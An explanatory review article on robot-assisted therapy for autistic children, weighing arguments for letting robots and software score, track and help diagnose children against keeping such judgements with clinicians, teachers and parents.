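# Human control over assessment in robot-assisted therapy for children with autism

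## What is assessed in a robot-assisted session, and who can do it

In robot-assisted therapy, a child practises social and communication skills with a small robot, usually with an adult sitting alongside. Many of these children are autistic. Autism is a lifelong neurodevelopmental condition in which people communicate and interact differently from others and tend to have restricted or repetitive behaviour and interests. Han, Weng and Xu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity*, cite an estimate of 61.8 million autistic people worldwide in 2021, about one person in 127.

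Assessment here means any judgement of what a child can do, how the child is doing, or whether the child is autistic. The robots used in therapy carry cameras and microphones, and software can use the recordings to score the child. A robot that a clinic bought as a playmate can therefore end up being used to assess the child's abilities, which has so far been the job of clinicians, teachers and parents.

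### What happens in a session

*The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies with autistic participants under 18, from searches that ran to April 2021. In 38 of them, the child worked with a robot and an adult, who typically ran the robot from a laptop. Children attended about eight sessions on average, each lasting roughly half an hour, and usually spent the first one getting used to the robot. The studies were small, averaging ten autistic children each. The adult was a researcher in 26 studies and a psychologist or psychotherapist in only ten. Much of the evidence on robots under adult control therefore comes from sessions that the child's own therapist did not run.

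The most common robot is NAO, a 58 cm tall humanoid that appeared in 17 of the 40 studies. Its sensors include two video cameras and four microphones, according to *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention*. Other robots in this field are Kaspar, a humanoid that the University of Hertfordshire designed for autistic children, and QTrobot, a humanoid with a screen for a face.

Therapists often divide the work into discrete trials. The robot or the adult gives one clear cue, the child responds or does not, and a consequence such as praise or help follows at once. After a short pause the next trial begins. The children practise imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (following another's gaze or pointing finger so that both attend to the same thing), which many autistic children find hard. Szymona, Maciejewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)*, describe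 a card game in which children practised taking turns with a parrot-like robot or a therapist. They also describe a twelve-week programme in Hong Kong, in which So and colleagues used animations of the NAO robot to teach 20 gestures, including a goodbye wave, to 20 autistic children aged 6 to 12 with IQs between 49 and 72. The children learned to recognise the gestures, then to imitate them, and then to use them in suitable social situations, spending four weeks on each stage.

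### One wave, four judgements

Suppose a six-year-old boy has reached the imitation stage. NAO lifts its right arm, waves, and plays a recorded "Do this". The next few seconds can inform four judgements, some with much greater consequences than others.

A person or the software must first judge whether the child is attending. This is a *live reading*, a judgement made during the session about the child's attention, mood or engagement. It determines whether the robot next waves again, waits, plays the child's name or stops for a break. An error usually wastes only a few seconds. If the software mistakes a sideways glance for inattention, for example, the robot repeats its cue to a child who was already watching. Mistaking distress for engagement is worse. In one trial of NAO with very young children, included in the review by Kouroupa and colleagues, three participants dropped out at the first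 session because of distress.

The boy now raises his hand to his chest and opens and closes his fingers. The *trial score* records whether he imitated the wave on this attempt, yes or no, based on a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. The rule has to specify how high the hand must go, how many seconds he has, and whether the attempt counts if the therapist nudged his elbow. The score determines whether he gets praise or another demonstration, and often how hard the next trial will be. A single wrong score does little harm, but a repeated error is more serious. If the camera loses sight of low hands, for example, a child who always waves low will repeatedly be marked as failing.

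After some weeks the marks form a pattern, say three successes in ten at the start and eight in ten now. A *progress judgement* is a conclusion from many sessions about what the child has learned and what to work on next. It should draw on more than the scores, since the boy may wave to NAO and never to his grandmother. Choosing what to work on next is also difficult. *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism* (Huijnen, Lexis and colleagues, 2016) reports on focus groups with 53 professionals from nine care organisations and special schools, who together named 74 objectives for autistic children. The professionals described fitting the objectives to each child, and changing them over time, as a crucial part of their work. The robots in the literature of the time addressed 24 of the 74 objectives. A wrong progress judgement wastes weeks or months of therapy,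 because the boy practises a wave he has already mastered or moves on from one he never understood.

The last judgement is *diagnosis*, the clinical finding that a child is or is not autistic. No competent clinician would base it on one wave, though difficulty with imitation may count as one observation among dozens. Most children in robot therapy have already been diagnosed, but some researchers have also used robots for this purpose. Alabdulkareem, Alhakbani and Al-Nafjan (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Research on Robot-Assisted Therapy for Children with Autism*, found one study, with 37 participants aged 2 to 11, that used a parrot-like robot as a screening tool. A missed diagnosis can delay a child's support for years, and a false one can lead a family to services the child does not need. Even without such errors, families wait a long time. Han and colleagues cite a Nigerian clinic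 where, on average, parents first noticed unusual development at 22.5 months and children were diagnosed at 44.7 months.

### How people make these judgements now

Therapists commonly score trials on a tally sheet while the session runs. This is quick, but the person scoring is also teaching and cannot rewind. Researchers mostly prefer video, which 34 of the 40 studies in the review by Kouroupa and colleagues used. Usually, at least two coders score the recordings against a written definition of the behaviour, and the researchers then check how far the coders agree.

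A raw percentage of agreement flatters the coders, because two people who tick "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of attempts on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each ticks "yes". If two coders each pass 80 of 100 waves and give the same mark to 90 of the 100, p_o is 0.90 and p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also matters for machines, because a program that learns from human scores takes on whatever inconsistency they contain.

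Coders can also agree and both be wrong. If they know that a child has just finished a course of robot sessions, they may both be inclined to see improvement, and in 38 of the 40 studies the people assessing the outcome were not blind to the treatment. Only two of the studies used standardised tests of social skills or emotional understanding. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pools five trials of social and communication skills, with 151 participants, and each trial used a different measure: a questionnaire on social behaviour, a clinical rating scale, or a count of joint attention, of gestures or of eye contact. The trials that counted joint attention and gestures found large gains over the comparison group, while those that used the clinical rating scale and counted eye contact found no significant difference between groups. A claim that a child "improved" with a robot is therefore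 hard to interpret without knowing who assessed the child and what they measured.

For diagnosis, clinicians have a far more standardised instrument, the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), now in its second edition. A trained clinician spends 40 to 60 minutes with the child and sets up planned occasions for social behaviour, such as calling the child's name, blowing bubbles or holding a pretend birthday party for a doll. The clinician chooses one of five modules according to the child's age and language, and looks for behaviour such as eye contact, pointing and shared enjoyment. Straight after the session, the clinician codes each item, generally from 0 for no sign of the atypical behaviour to 2 or 3 for marked signs, then adds up selected codes and compares the total with a cut-off. To reach a diagnosis, specialists weigh this total together with interviews, the child's developmental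 history and the views of colleagues from other disciplines.

In the ADOS, the same person prompts the child and judges the response. A clinician who sees a child turn away from the bubbles can try them again before deciding what the reaction meant. Robots make it possible to separate these two jobs. Szymona and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which two small CommU robots acted out a birthday scene based on the ADOS, from putting candles on the cake to clearing up afterwards. Robots can act out such a scene whether a clinician or a computer judges the child's reaction.

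### Three ways to control the robot

In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot's speech and movement. Researchers call this Wizard of Oz when the child does not know that someone is controlling the robot. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes Probo, a soft robot that looks like a stuffed elephant, whose operator could adapt at once when a child did something unexpected. With another robot, the plush Romibo, a parent or therapist can type any sentence on an iPad and the robot speaks it. The main advantage of teleoperation is the operator's sensitivity to the child, but Huijnen and colleagues point out that it increases the workload and often requires an extra technician in the room.

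Under *full autonomy*, software selects the robot's every action and nobody steers it during the session. In *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, Maure and Bruno (2025) count even a robot that follows a handwritten script as fully autonomous, provided that no person has to step in. A more ambitious example is HUMANE, a humanoid robot whose developers tested it on 119 children with diagnosed autism, suspected autism or no autism diagnosis. In *Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism*, the experimenter only had to start the program. The robot system prompted and praised the child, detected atypical gaze and repetitive movements, and added up how long they lasted.

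*Supervised autonomy* lies between these arrangements. The therapist sets the goals, the robot proposes or starts actions towards them, and the therapist can stop or replace any action. Engineers in DREAM, a European project on robot-enhanced therapy, proposed it in *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) because they considered full autonomy unrealistic at the time. In *DREAM Lite* (2021), Mazel and Matu adapted the project's protocols for clinicians to use outside the laboratory.

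Reviews differ widely on how common each mode is. Huijnen and colleagues, who ran their search in February 2015, found teleoperation in 19 autism studies (60%), autonomous robots in 10 (31%) and a mixture in 3 (9%). In the later review by Kouroupa and colleagues, only 2 of 40 studies used a fully autonomous robot. By contrast, Maure and Bruno report that 68.6% of 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023 used fully autonomous robots, while 17.1% used semi-autonomous robots and 14.3% used non-autonomous ones.

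This is weak evidence that therapists have given up control of the robot. Maure and Bruno covered every use of socially assistive robots, including receptionists and waiters, and deliberately chose search terms that favour automated systems. They also did not code who sets the goals, so a robot that picks its own actions towards a person's goal counts as fully autonomous. So does a robot whose operator may step in but does not have to, and many cases of supervised autonomy would therefore be counted in the 68.6%. Autonomy also varies with the type of study. *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, which covers all fields, found that technical studies tend to run NAO autonomously, while studies of users tend to use Wizard of Oz.

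The same gap appears between research and practice. Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) analysed five years of research on human-robot interaction and found that researchers overwhelmingly develop and envision autonomous robots. In therapy for autistic children, however, Elbeleidy (2022) wrote that therapists in practice teleoperate both the robot's motion and its dialogue. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) still described Wizard of Oz as the basis of most robot therapies for the mental health of neurodivergent children, though it relied on older work for the claim. On this evidence, a person probably still operates the robot in most robot-assisted autism therapy. None of these sources reports supervised autonomy separately, so its share is unknown.

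### Control of actions and control of conclusions

Teleoperation, full autonomy and supervised autonomy differ in who decides what the robot does. None of them determines who interprets the child's behaviour, so a person can control the robot without controlling the conclusions drawn about the child.

Control of the robot's actions can be separate from control of the assessment. A robot can run through its script with no operator while two researchers score every wave from video. A therapist can also steer each movement by hand while software estimates from the camera image whether the child is looking at the robot. Alabdulkareem and colleagues report that Di Nuovo and colleagues built neural networks to make this estimate, which does not depend on who is moving the robot's arms. With HUMANE, the machine controls both the robot's actions and the assessment.

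Progress judgements and diagnosis are the easiest to separate from the choice of the robot's actions, because they can wait until the session is over. Live readings and trial scores are harder to separate. *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum* describes robot sessions that adapt to the child by automatically detecting engagement and gaze. Such a robot needs some reading of the child to choose its next action, so a therapist who delegates the action also delegates at least a provisional judgement. If she then overrides the action, the judgement may still stand. Suppose the software marks the boy's low wave as a failure and proposes another demonstration. The therapist, who saw the wave, overrides the proposal and makes the robot praise him. Unless the system also lets her correct the score, the log will still show a failure, which will count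 in next month's chart of his progress.

Writers on autonomy often move between control of the robot and control of the assessment without noting the change. The organisers of a workshop, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), suggested that autonomy under a therapist's supervision could lighten the therapist's burden both in the session and in "longer-term diagnostic tasks". Help in the session means help with running the robot, while help with diagnosis involves clinical judgement. Standard labels for autonomy do not show this difference either. Maure and Bruno code sensing separately from action, but they exclude sensors whose data are used only for analysis after the session. By their definitions, a robot that a therapist operates entirely by hand is non-autonomous, even if software scores the recordings overnight and nobody checks the result.

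## The case for letting the robot measure the child

Yale computer scientist Brian Scassellati first outlined how social robots could help diagnose autism, according to *The Use of Social Robots in the Diagnosis of Autism* (2022). His group had spent three years working with autism clinicians at the Yale Child Study Center, who carried out more than 130 diagnostic evaluations of children a year. In *Using social robots to study abnormal social development* (2005), Scassellati pointed out that no blood test, genetic screen or brain scan can detect autism. He wrote that clinicians rely on an "intuitive feel" for the child's social skills, then score it using protocols he considered imprecise and subjective. He reported that they disagreed widely about individual children, which makes it harder to choose a treatment and to compare studies.

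His remedy was "quantitative, objective measurements of social response". Cameras and microphones could record a child at play or in an ordinary evaluation, and a robot could prompt the child and record the response. *How Social Robots Will Help Us to Diagnose, Treat, and Understand Autism* (Scassellati, 2007) made the same case at greater length.

### What sensors record and a busy therapist misses

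A therapist who is teaching a child to wave cannot also time every glance. Scassellati's group therefore fitted some of the clinic's evaluation rooms with cameras, microphones and software like that of its social robots. The equipment ran during standard evaluations without changing the procedure. One system tracked people's positions in the room, because how often and how closely a child approaches an adult is easy to measure. It followed toddlers even when they crouched in a corner or disappeared behind another person. The toddlers had little chance to wander, though, because the parent and the experimenter tried to keep them at the table.

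The clinic also used an eye tracker mounted on a baseball cap. How long autistic adolescents and adults looked at different parts of a social scene predicted their real-life social competence, with an average correlation of 0.63. That corresponds to about 40% of the variation in social competence, which is a lot for one measure, but the participants were much older than most children in robot therapy.

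Scassellati found no standardised clinical measure of tone of voice, and the only research instrument took so much work that clinicians seldom used it. His group wrote software that sorted utterances into five kinds, such as approval and prohibition. On speech from typical adults, it was right more than 75% of the time, compared with 90% for human listeners. Even so, software that roughly measures every utterance may be more useful than a precise instrument that clinicians seldom have time to use.

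Sensors might also pick up progress that standard tests miss. In The Transmitter's *New technologies may aid early detection of autism*, the autism researcher Connie Kasari argued that standardised tests are less meaningful for children who speak very little, and that "automated or creative measures" are needed for small but important changes. One example in the article is a boy who used a simple sentence to ask for a ball for the first time.

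### The same prompt for every child

Assessments such as the ADOS use planned prompts for social behaviour, which clinicians call "presses". Scassellati saw three advantages in letting a robot do the prompting. It could probe for behaviour that is rare or seldom appears in the clinic, repeat a press identically, and collect data without a clinician present.

Identical repetition matters because a child's score depends partly on the adult. A therapist who has watched a boy fail three times to wave may slow down, smile more or nudge his elbow on the fourth attempt. That is good teaching, but it makes the fourth score hard to compare with the first or with another child's. NAO can wave at the same speed and say the same words each time. Scassellati went further and described both the prompt and the recording as "free from subjective bias". He expected this to make it much simpler to compare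 children or follow one child over time.

Robots may also draw out more behaviour to measure. Scassellati tested ESRA, a simple robot face, with seven autistic and six typically developing children, whose average age was 3.4 years. The robot followed a fixed script in one condition, and in the other a hidden experimenter triggered its actions in response to the child. The typically developing children soon lost interest in the scripted robot. The autistic children attended to it for almost the whole session in both conditions, and often smiled at it, spoke to it and made eye contact, which many of them rarely did in everyday settings. A clinician would have more to score in such a session, but the score would describe how the child behaves with a robot.

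A team in Wrocław, Poland, credited Scassellati with this idea and tried it on turn-taking. Five autistic and five typically developing children aged 5.5 to 6.5 played two games with a NAO robot. In one, the robot asked them to touch its head, palm or leg. In the other, it danced and they could copy it. Six raters who worked with children with developmental difficulties scored the videos without knowing the diagnoses. In the touching game, 29 of 30 ratings of typically developing children recorded at least one touch per command, compared with 7 of 30 for autistic children. In the dance, 23 of 30 ratings of typically developing children fell in the higher-scoring group, compared with 7 of 30 for autistic children.

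These differences are large, but the 30 ratings in each group came from only five children, and the statistical tests treated those ratings as independent. The robot's prompts were also less uniform in practice than its program specified. NAO's sensors sometimes failed to register a touch, so the child had to try again, and the raters counted the extra touches as turn-taking.

The study also measured agreement among human raters. Their Kendall's W was 0.65, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The team considered this satisfactory, but a machine that always applies the same rule could be more consistent. The evidence that roboticists cite for disagreement over diagnosis is rather old. Scassellati in 2005 and a Croatian team in 2019 both cited a reliability study by Klin, Lang and colleagues from 2000, which tested diagnostic criteria that have since been replaced.

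### Hours of scoring and months of waiting

The remaining argument concerns labour. *Four Tasks of a Robot-assisted Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnostic Protocol* (Petric, Hrvatinić and colleagues, 2014) called diagnosis "a slow and tedious process" that depends on expertise clinicians take years to acquire. *Towards a Robot-Assisted Autism Diagnostic Protocol* (Petric, Tolić and colleagues) added that some people who want to become evaluators may be unable to obtain or afford the training. Research has the same bottleneck. In Wrocław, six people had to watch every recording to score ten children.

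Families face delays in diagnosis. According to The Transmitter, parents often report their first concerns at around 16 to 18 months, and clinicians can reliably detect autism at around 24 months, but a formal diagnosis is usually possible only at 30 to 36 months. Equipment can record gaze earlier and in more detail than a typical evaluation does, and Scassellati hoped that such measures might lead to a screening test for infants and toddlers.

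If the wait is due to a shortage of trained examiners, a robot that runs and scores part of the evaluation could shorten it by freeing some of their time. It would do little for families who live too far from any clinic. For them, Scassellati described Playtest, a small device that parents could take home. When the child presses a button, Playtest plays one of two audio clips and records the choice and the time. Scassellati wrote that an unusual lack of preference for speech sounds is among the most robust predictors of a later autism diagnosis. Playtest has no face or arms, so this part of his case supports cheap sensors at least as much as robots.

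### A robot-run version of the ADOS

Engineers and autism specialists in Zagreb turned the idea into a diagnostic protocol based on the ADOS. Petric and colleagues described the first four clinical trials with preschool children in 2014 and concluded that "much work remains to be done". Petric and Kovacic (2019), in *Design and Validation of MOMDP Models for Child–Robot Interaction*, tested a later version with four tasks:

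- NAO calls the child by name, and the child passes by making eye contact.
- NAO turns its head or points towards a second NAO, and the child passes by looking at that robot.
- NAO plays music, flashes its lights and moves, to see whether the child combines sounds, eye contact and gestures in a request to play.
- NAO demonstrates a jump with a toy frog and a drink from a cup, and the child imitates each action.

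The software then has to get from these responses to a judgement about the child. It keeps a probability for each of three possibilities, which the engineers labelled low-functioning autism, high-functioning autism and typical development. Each response changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

b′(s) = p(o | s, a) · b(s) / Σ p(o | s′, a) · b(s′)

Here b(s) is the probability, before the response, that the child is of type s, and b′(s) is the probability after it. The term p(o | s, a) is the chance that a child of type s gives response o to the robot's action a, and the sum is over all types.

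The software estimates the child's engagement in the same way, starting with a probability of 0.10 that the child is highly engaged. The engineers assumed that the software would detect eye contact with probability 0.8 if the child is highly engaged and 0.2 if not. Detecting eye contact once therefore raises the estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and detecting it a second time raises the estimate to 0.64.

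The team needed to know how often each of the three types of child gives each response, but it found no public dataset for children aged two to six. It therefore surveyed eight clinicians with an average of eight years' experience. For most questions, the clinicians estimated how many children out of ten, of a given type, would react in a given way to a given prompt. The software uses these answers as its probabilities. This weakens the claim that the robot is free from subjective bias, because the robot applies the clinicians' expectations. It applies them consistently, but any mistake in them would affect every child.

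Petric and Kovacic recruited 14 preschool children, eight with an autism diagnosis and six typically developing. A clinician stood beside the robot and a parent sat behind the child. The detection software was not accurate enough to work alone, so an operator behind a two-way mirror corrected the robot whenever it misread a response that determined its next step. The researchers took the other responses from video and calculated the robot's final probabilities afterwards. Some children did not finish all the tasks, because the robot failed or because they were afraid or unwilling.

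To check the results, autism experts from the project team read anonymised transcripts and judged whether the behaviour in each task looked typical, autistic or inconclusive. The team did not use the children's diagnoses as the standard. The autistic children practised similar tasks almost daily and were at ease with the robot, while some of the typically developing children were shy.

| Task | Judged typical | Judged autistic | Inconclusive |
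|---|---|---|---|
| Response to name | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Joint attention | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Imitation | 4 | 4 | 3 |

When the experts reached a clear verdict, the robot's average probabilities favoured the same one, though with little confidence in the play request. Petric and Kovacic present this agreement as curves of average probability, without a kappa. When the experts could not decide, the software still tended towards one of the two autism categories. The joint attention results suggest a problem with the protocol itself. Only eight children in the study were autistic, so at least four of the twelve who took part in this task must have been typically developing, yet the experts judged just one performance typical.

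The experts also read the same record of prompts and responses that the software processed, so their agreement shows that the software can draw similar conclusions from a corrected record, not that the robot could produce such a record alone. Petric's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Robot-Assisted Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnostics Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, reported sessions with 15 children and called the robot's conclusions "comparable to assessment of autism experts". The University of Zagreb's project page, *Autism Diagnostic Observation with Robot Evaluator*, adds the necessary condition "given perfect observations of social cues". Petric and Kovacic thought NAO was unlikely to perform the tasks autonomously in the near future, and expected a room full of sensors to help it.

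### From two categories to a spectrum

In 10,000 simulated runs of each task, the Zagreb software mostly separated typical behaviour from what the team called low-functioning autism, but it could not reliably identify the middle category, high-functioning autism. The clinicians had not named any response as most likely in that group, so every response pushed the estimate towards one of the other two categories.

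In *Towards a Full Spectrum Diagnosis of Autistic Behaviours using Human Robot Interactions* (2018), Bartlett, Belpaeme and Thill saw this as a general fault in automated diagnosis. They discuss an algorithm by Wall and colleagues that used only 8 of 29 ADOS behaviours. Its developers had left out the middle diagnostic classes, and it then labelled people in the middle of the spectrum as non-autistic. Bone and colleagues used all the ADOS codes and obtained a more robust system, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when they included the middle classes.

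Bartlett and colleagues proposed to place each behaviour on a continuous scale using *conceptors*, which store patterns of activity in a neural network. The network first learns two extremes, for example typical speech and markedly atypical speech, and a separate conceptor stores the pattern each one produces. The system can represent the cases in between by mixing the two conceptors in different proportions, much as a system that has learned walking and running can generate jogging. It could then place a child's speech on the scale after training on fewer examples than ordinary machine learning needs. A robot could use the result to choose its next prompt.

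The researchers had not yet tested this plan on children. They intended to train the system on data from DREAM, the European project whose robot worked under a therapist's supervision. The plan assumes that each behaviour varies along a continuum, and Scassellati's pilot work on gaze casts some doubt on this. He trained simple models to predict where a person would look, scored so that 50 was chance and 100 was perfect. A model of one typical viewer scored 86 on other typical viewers, while a model of one autistic viewer scored only 73 on other autistic viewers and 72 on typical ones. If autistic people differ from each other as much as from everyone else, a single "markedly atypical" pattern may not represent them well. Bartlett and colleagues would partly avoid this problem by handling features of speech such as volume, intonation and stress separately.

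### A "co-therapist" in Madrid

A more recent robot makes its measurements during therapy. Agencia SINC's *Crean un robot con inteligencia emocional para terapias de niños con autismo* reported that a team at CSIC, the Spanish national research council, had developed a low-cost "co-therapist" and begun its first tests in Madrid in June. The robot uses artificial intelligence to interpret a child's tone of voice and gestures. Mathematical models then select its actions and emotional expressions without an operator, and predict how the child and the therapist might react. According to Diario de Navarra's *El CSIC desarrolla un pequeño robot provisto de inteligencia emocional* (2026), the robot is meant to improve children's language, social communication and mood.

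The robot takes the live readings and decides what to do next. The word "co-therapist" implies that the therapist remains part of the session. The robot's described tasks don't include judging progress or making a diagnosis, so people still do both. The tests began only in June 2026, so the robot is better evidence of what engineers now want to build than of how well it works.

### Instrument or replacement

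Most supporters of robot measurement want the robot to be an instrument for human evaluators. Scassellati wrote in both papers that the information from sensors and robots "will not replace the expert judgment of a trained clinician". The Zagreb project describes its robots as "co-evaluators to help a human evaluator". Picard and Rudovic, who worked on emotion-reading machines at the MIT Media Lab, want such machines to "offload the tasks that are hard for people to do" (*Intelligent robots could prove to be a boon for autism therapies*).

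Some longer-term aims go further. *Functional Imitation Tasks in the Context of Robot-assisted Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnostics*, also from Zagreb, gives "fully autonomous execution of diagnostic tasks" as a future goal. That would remove the operator, though a clinician could still make the diagnosis. The Wrocław team comes closest to replacing the clinician. It regards its present games as a "supplementary tool" for specialists, but eventually wants a system that "will enable automatic diagnosis with high reliability".

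The promise to leave diagnosis to clinicians does not cover the other levels of assessment. Scassellati also wanted robots to track individual children over time and measure whether a therapy works, which would give software a large part in judging progress. Trial scores are even easier to hand over to software, since a machine can produce hundreds in a session and few clinicians would have time to check them.

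## The case for keeping judgement with clinicians, teachers and parents

Researchers have often asked practitioners and parents what they think of robots in therapy, but have seldom asked them who should assess the child. Most of the recorded objections are to robots that teach, comfort or replace people. Some of these objections apply equally to software that scores a child from video, but others hardly apply.

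### Whom researchers asked, and about what

In *Educators' Views on Using Humanoid Robots With Autistic Learners in Special Education*, Alcorn, Ainger and colleagues (2019) interviewed 31 people in England who worked with autistic children in specialist settings. They included teachers, teaching assistants and speech and language therapists. The researchers showed them pictures of six robots, including NAO and Kaspar, without explaining what the robots could do, and asked how such a robot might help children learn. Almost everyone was open to the idea. They expected staff to plan each use around the individual child, and one member of a focus group said that "the adult always needs to be in control". When educators imagined a robot responding to a child, the robot always worked towards goals that teachers had already set.

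Nobody in the study mentioned robots that assess children or identify their needs, but this is not evidence of opposition. Discussion of robots lasted only 5 to 12 minutes in the individual interviews, and almost none of the educators had experience with robots, so the idea may not have occurred to them. The interviews were part of DE-ENIGMA, a European project that was developing software to process autistic children's behaviour in real time.

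Alcorn and colleagues also summarise earlier work in three countries. In the Netherlands, Huijnen and colleagues worked with autism professionals and others on ten detailed plans for sessions with Kaspar, each setting out what the child, the robot and the professional would do. The group expected success to depend heavily on the person operating the robot. In the UK, Hughes-Roberts and Brown showed NAO to 20 special education teachers, whose reservations were mostly practical. They wanted quick, simple controls and thought a new robot might distract pupils. In Canada, Diep and colleagues interviewed six teachers, who doubted that a robot could offer face-to-face contact or emotional comfort. These findings all concern running the session rather than scoring.

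In *Designing socially assistive robots for clinical practice*, Oliva, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week online discussion with 13 speech-language pathologists in the United States. Most had no experience of such robots, and their clients were not only autistic children. Several wanted a robot to record data so that they could take part in the activity. They were less willing to let it decide whether a child had pronounced a sound correctly, and they wanted to keep clinical decisions for themselves. "The robot is a tool. I am still the clinician," one wrote. The researchers did not watch anyone use a robot, and they acknowledge that they had to interpret some very brief comments.

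*Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues, 2026) is the study that deals most directly with assessment, though it did not concern autism. It used focus groups to discuss a robot that would help assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11. Two parents and five professionals in the UK discussed children with developmental language disorder, who have difficulty understanding or using spoken language. Seven professionals in Sweden discussed children whose families had been forced to migrate. The facilitators presented participants with activities, such as describing a picture, copying gestures and taking turns at a sorting game, during which the robot could gather signs of how a child was doing. Participants thought that a robot might make screening more accessible and efficient, but insisted that it should supplement people and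 that an adult should be present.

### Objections that apply to assessment

People who know a child can interpret behaviour that would mislead a stranger. One parent in the UK groups said that her son, now 18, still answers "I don't know" even when asked what his favourite game is. She explained that children with his condition often prefer this answer to risking a wrong one. Software that follows a written rule would count it as a failure to answer, but his mother would know that it reflects his confidence more than his knowledge.

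Knowing the child matters more for judging progress, which requires explaining a pattern of scores, than for scoring a single trial, where scores have to be comparable between children. Familiarity can also bias people towards seeing improvement. Schools cannot always provide an adult who knows the child. One educator in England said that some pupils refuse to talk to supply teachers and assistants who come in for a day, because of how these adults dress, smell or speak.

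Sensors also miss the circumstances of a session. The American pathologists described having to cut sessions short because a child arrived late or became distressed. A chart of the results would show a poor day but not the reason. A professional in the UK groups asked how a robot would interpret a child who needs longer to process a question. Suppose NAO allows five seconds for the wave, and the boy begins to raise his arm in the sixth. The software would record a failure, but a therapist would probably see that he was about to wave.

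A therapist can supply some of this context, for example by lengthening the time limit or adding a note to the record. Only the family knows about other circumstances, such as a bad night at home, and a clinician will miss them too unless she asks. Human records don't always preserve the context either. Some of the pathologists filled in their data at the end of the session or the day, and acknowledged that they could lose details this way. An automatic count with a therapist's note attached might well preserve more than either alone.

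A more serious limitation is that the robot observes the child only during their sessions together. One pathologist asked whether a child who did well with the robot would do the same with another child in the playground. An educator in England pointed out that a robot will wait as long as a child needs, whereas an adult getting on a bus has to swipe the pass and move on. Success with a robot that waits may therefore overstate what a child can do elsewhere. This is a good reason not to let software judge progress from robot sessions alone. Better cameras would not solve the problem, because the missing evidence is at home and at school. It is also a reason for therapists not to rely on what they see in the clinic. Parents and teachers are best placed to say whether a child uses a skill such as waving with other people.

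Many participants expected the machine to make mistakes. An educator in England doubted that a robot could recognise the different ways in which autistic people express the same emotion. The pathologists thought that software might miss slight distortions of speech that a trained listener would notice. A robot that praised a mispronounced sound would teach the child to repeat it. In the groups that Dogan and colleagues ran, participants worried that models trained on typically developing children would misjudge other children, and one parent asked whether one robot could suit every level of language disorder.

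These are reasonable predictions, but nobody in the three studies checked a system's scores against a clinician's. The objection also weakens if the software becomes more accurate. A fair comparison would count human errors too, including cases where nobody makes a judgement. A senior staff member in the English study complained that schools adopt expensive programmes with "nobody assessing as to whether or not it is working". She wanted a check before and after each programme, which a robot that kept a reliable count could help provide.

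Responsibility would be a reason to keep judgement with people even if the software never made a mistake. Oliva and colleagues point out that therapists are liable for what is done in their name. The professionals in the UK groups noted that a child who is asked how she feels may reveal that she is in danger. They wanted a clear procedure for such disclosures and someone in the room who could follow them up. Participants in Sweden added that children should know from the start that other people will see what they tell the robot, and that someone will act if there is serious concern.

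A person responsible for an assessment must be able to see the grounds for its conclusion, reject it if necessary and act on it. She can leave counting a child's waves to software, just as a paediatrician can take responsibility for a diagnosis that rests partly on a laboratory's blood test. But the paediatrician must understand what the test measures and how often it is wrong, and practitioners cannot yet assume they have that understanding of software that analyses children's behaviour.

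Someone must also decide what is worth measuring. In the Zagreb protocol, eye contact counted as a pass. Richardson and Coeckelbergh (2017), in *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD*, question the assumption behind such goals. They mention a member of a support group for autistic adults whose T-shirt read "eye contact is overrated", and note that in some cultures it is disrespectful for a young person to hold an older person's gaze. Software can count a child's glances, but the count does not show whether the child would be better off making more of them. Even with the scores they already keep, some of the American pathologists feared that strict data collection could hide progress that is harder to count, such as a child starting a conversation unprompted.

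This is perhaps the strongest argument for human judgement, since better sensors would not answer it. But it doesn't show that clinicians alone should choose the goals. Autistic people know from experience what such goals are like to live with, yet the studies in England, the United States, the UK and Sweden consulted only adults who work with or raise children. For the ethics white book, the team interviewed two autistic children and attended meetings of a social group for adults with Asperger's, a diagnosis now included in autism.

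### Objections to being replaced

Other concerns are mainly about robots replacing the therapist beside the child. The American pathologists did not want a robot to replace the relationships they build in therapy. One participant in the UK groups thought questions about feelings require a person with empathy, who can slow down and allow breaks. Software that scores a video after the session would leave the therapist's relationship with the child intact. It might even improve that relationship, since some pathologists said that having to record everything made their interactions with children less spontaneous.

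The relationship can also distort the assessment. Participants in both countries observed that children try to work out which answer an adult wants. A British professional thought a child might assume that a robot has no expectations, and so answer more freely. A robot could also make it easier to talk about things that cause shame. But the Swedish participants warned that families forced to migrate might fear that recorded information would affect their immigration status. Parents might also feel that the health service valued them less if their child saw a robot, much as some adult patients take offence at seeing a nurse instead of a doctor. A family that distrusts the service may tell it less. None of these studies measured whether children reveal more to a robot or to a person, so using a robot could make the assessment more or less accurate.

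Several educators in England worried about losing skills. One was afraid of relying on the robot to communicate with her pupils. Another said that special needs staff learn to empathise with a child who finds it hard to move from one activity to the next, and should not leave this work to a robot. Both were talking about teaching, and none of the educators applied the concern to assessment. It could extend there, because a therapist who no longer scores a child's waves may become worse at noticing a poor one. This has to be tested on people who work with automated systems.

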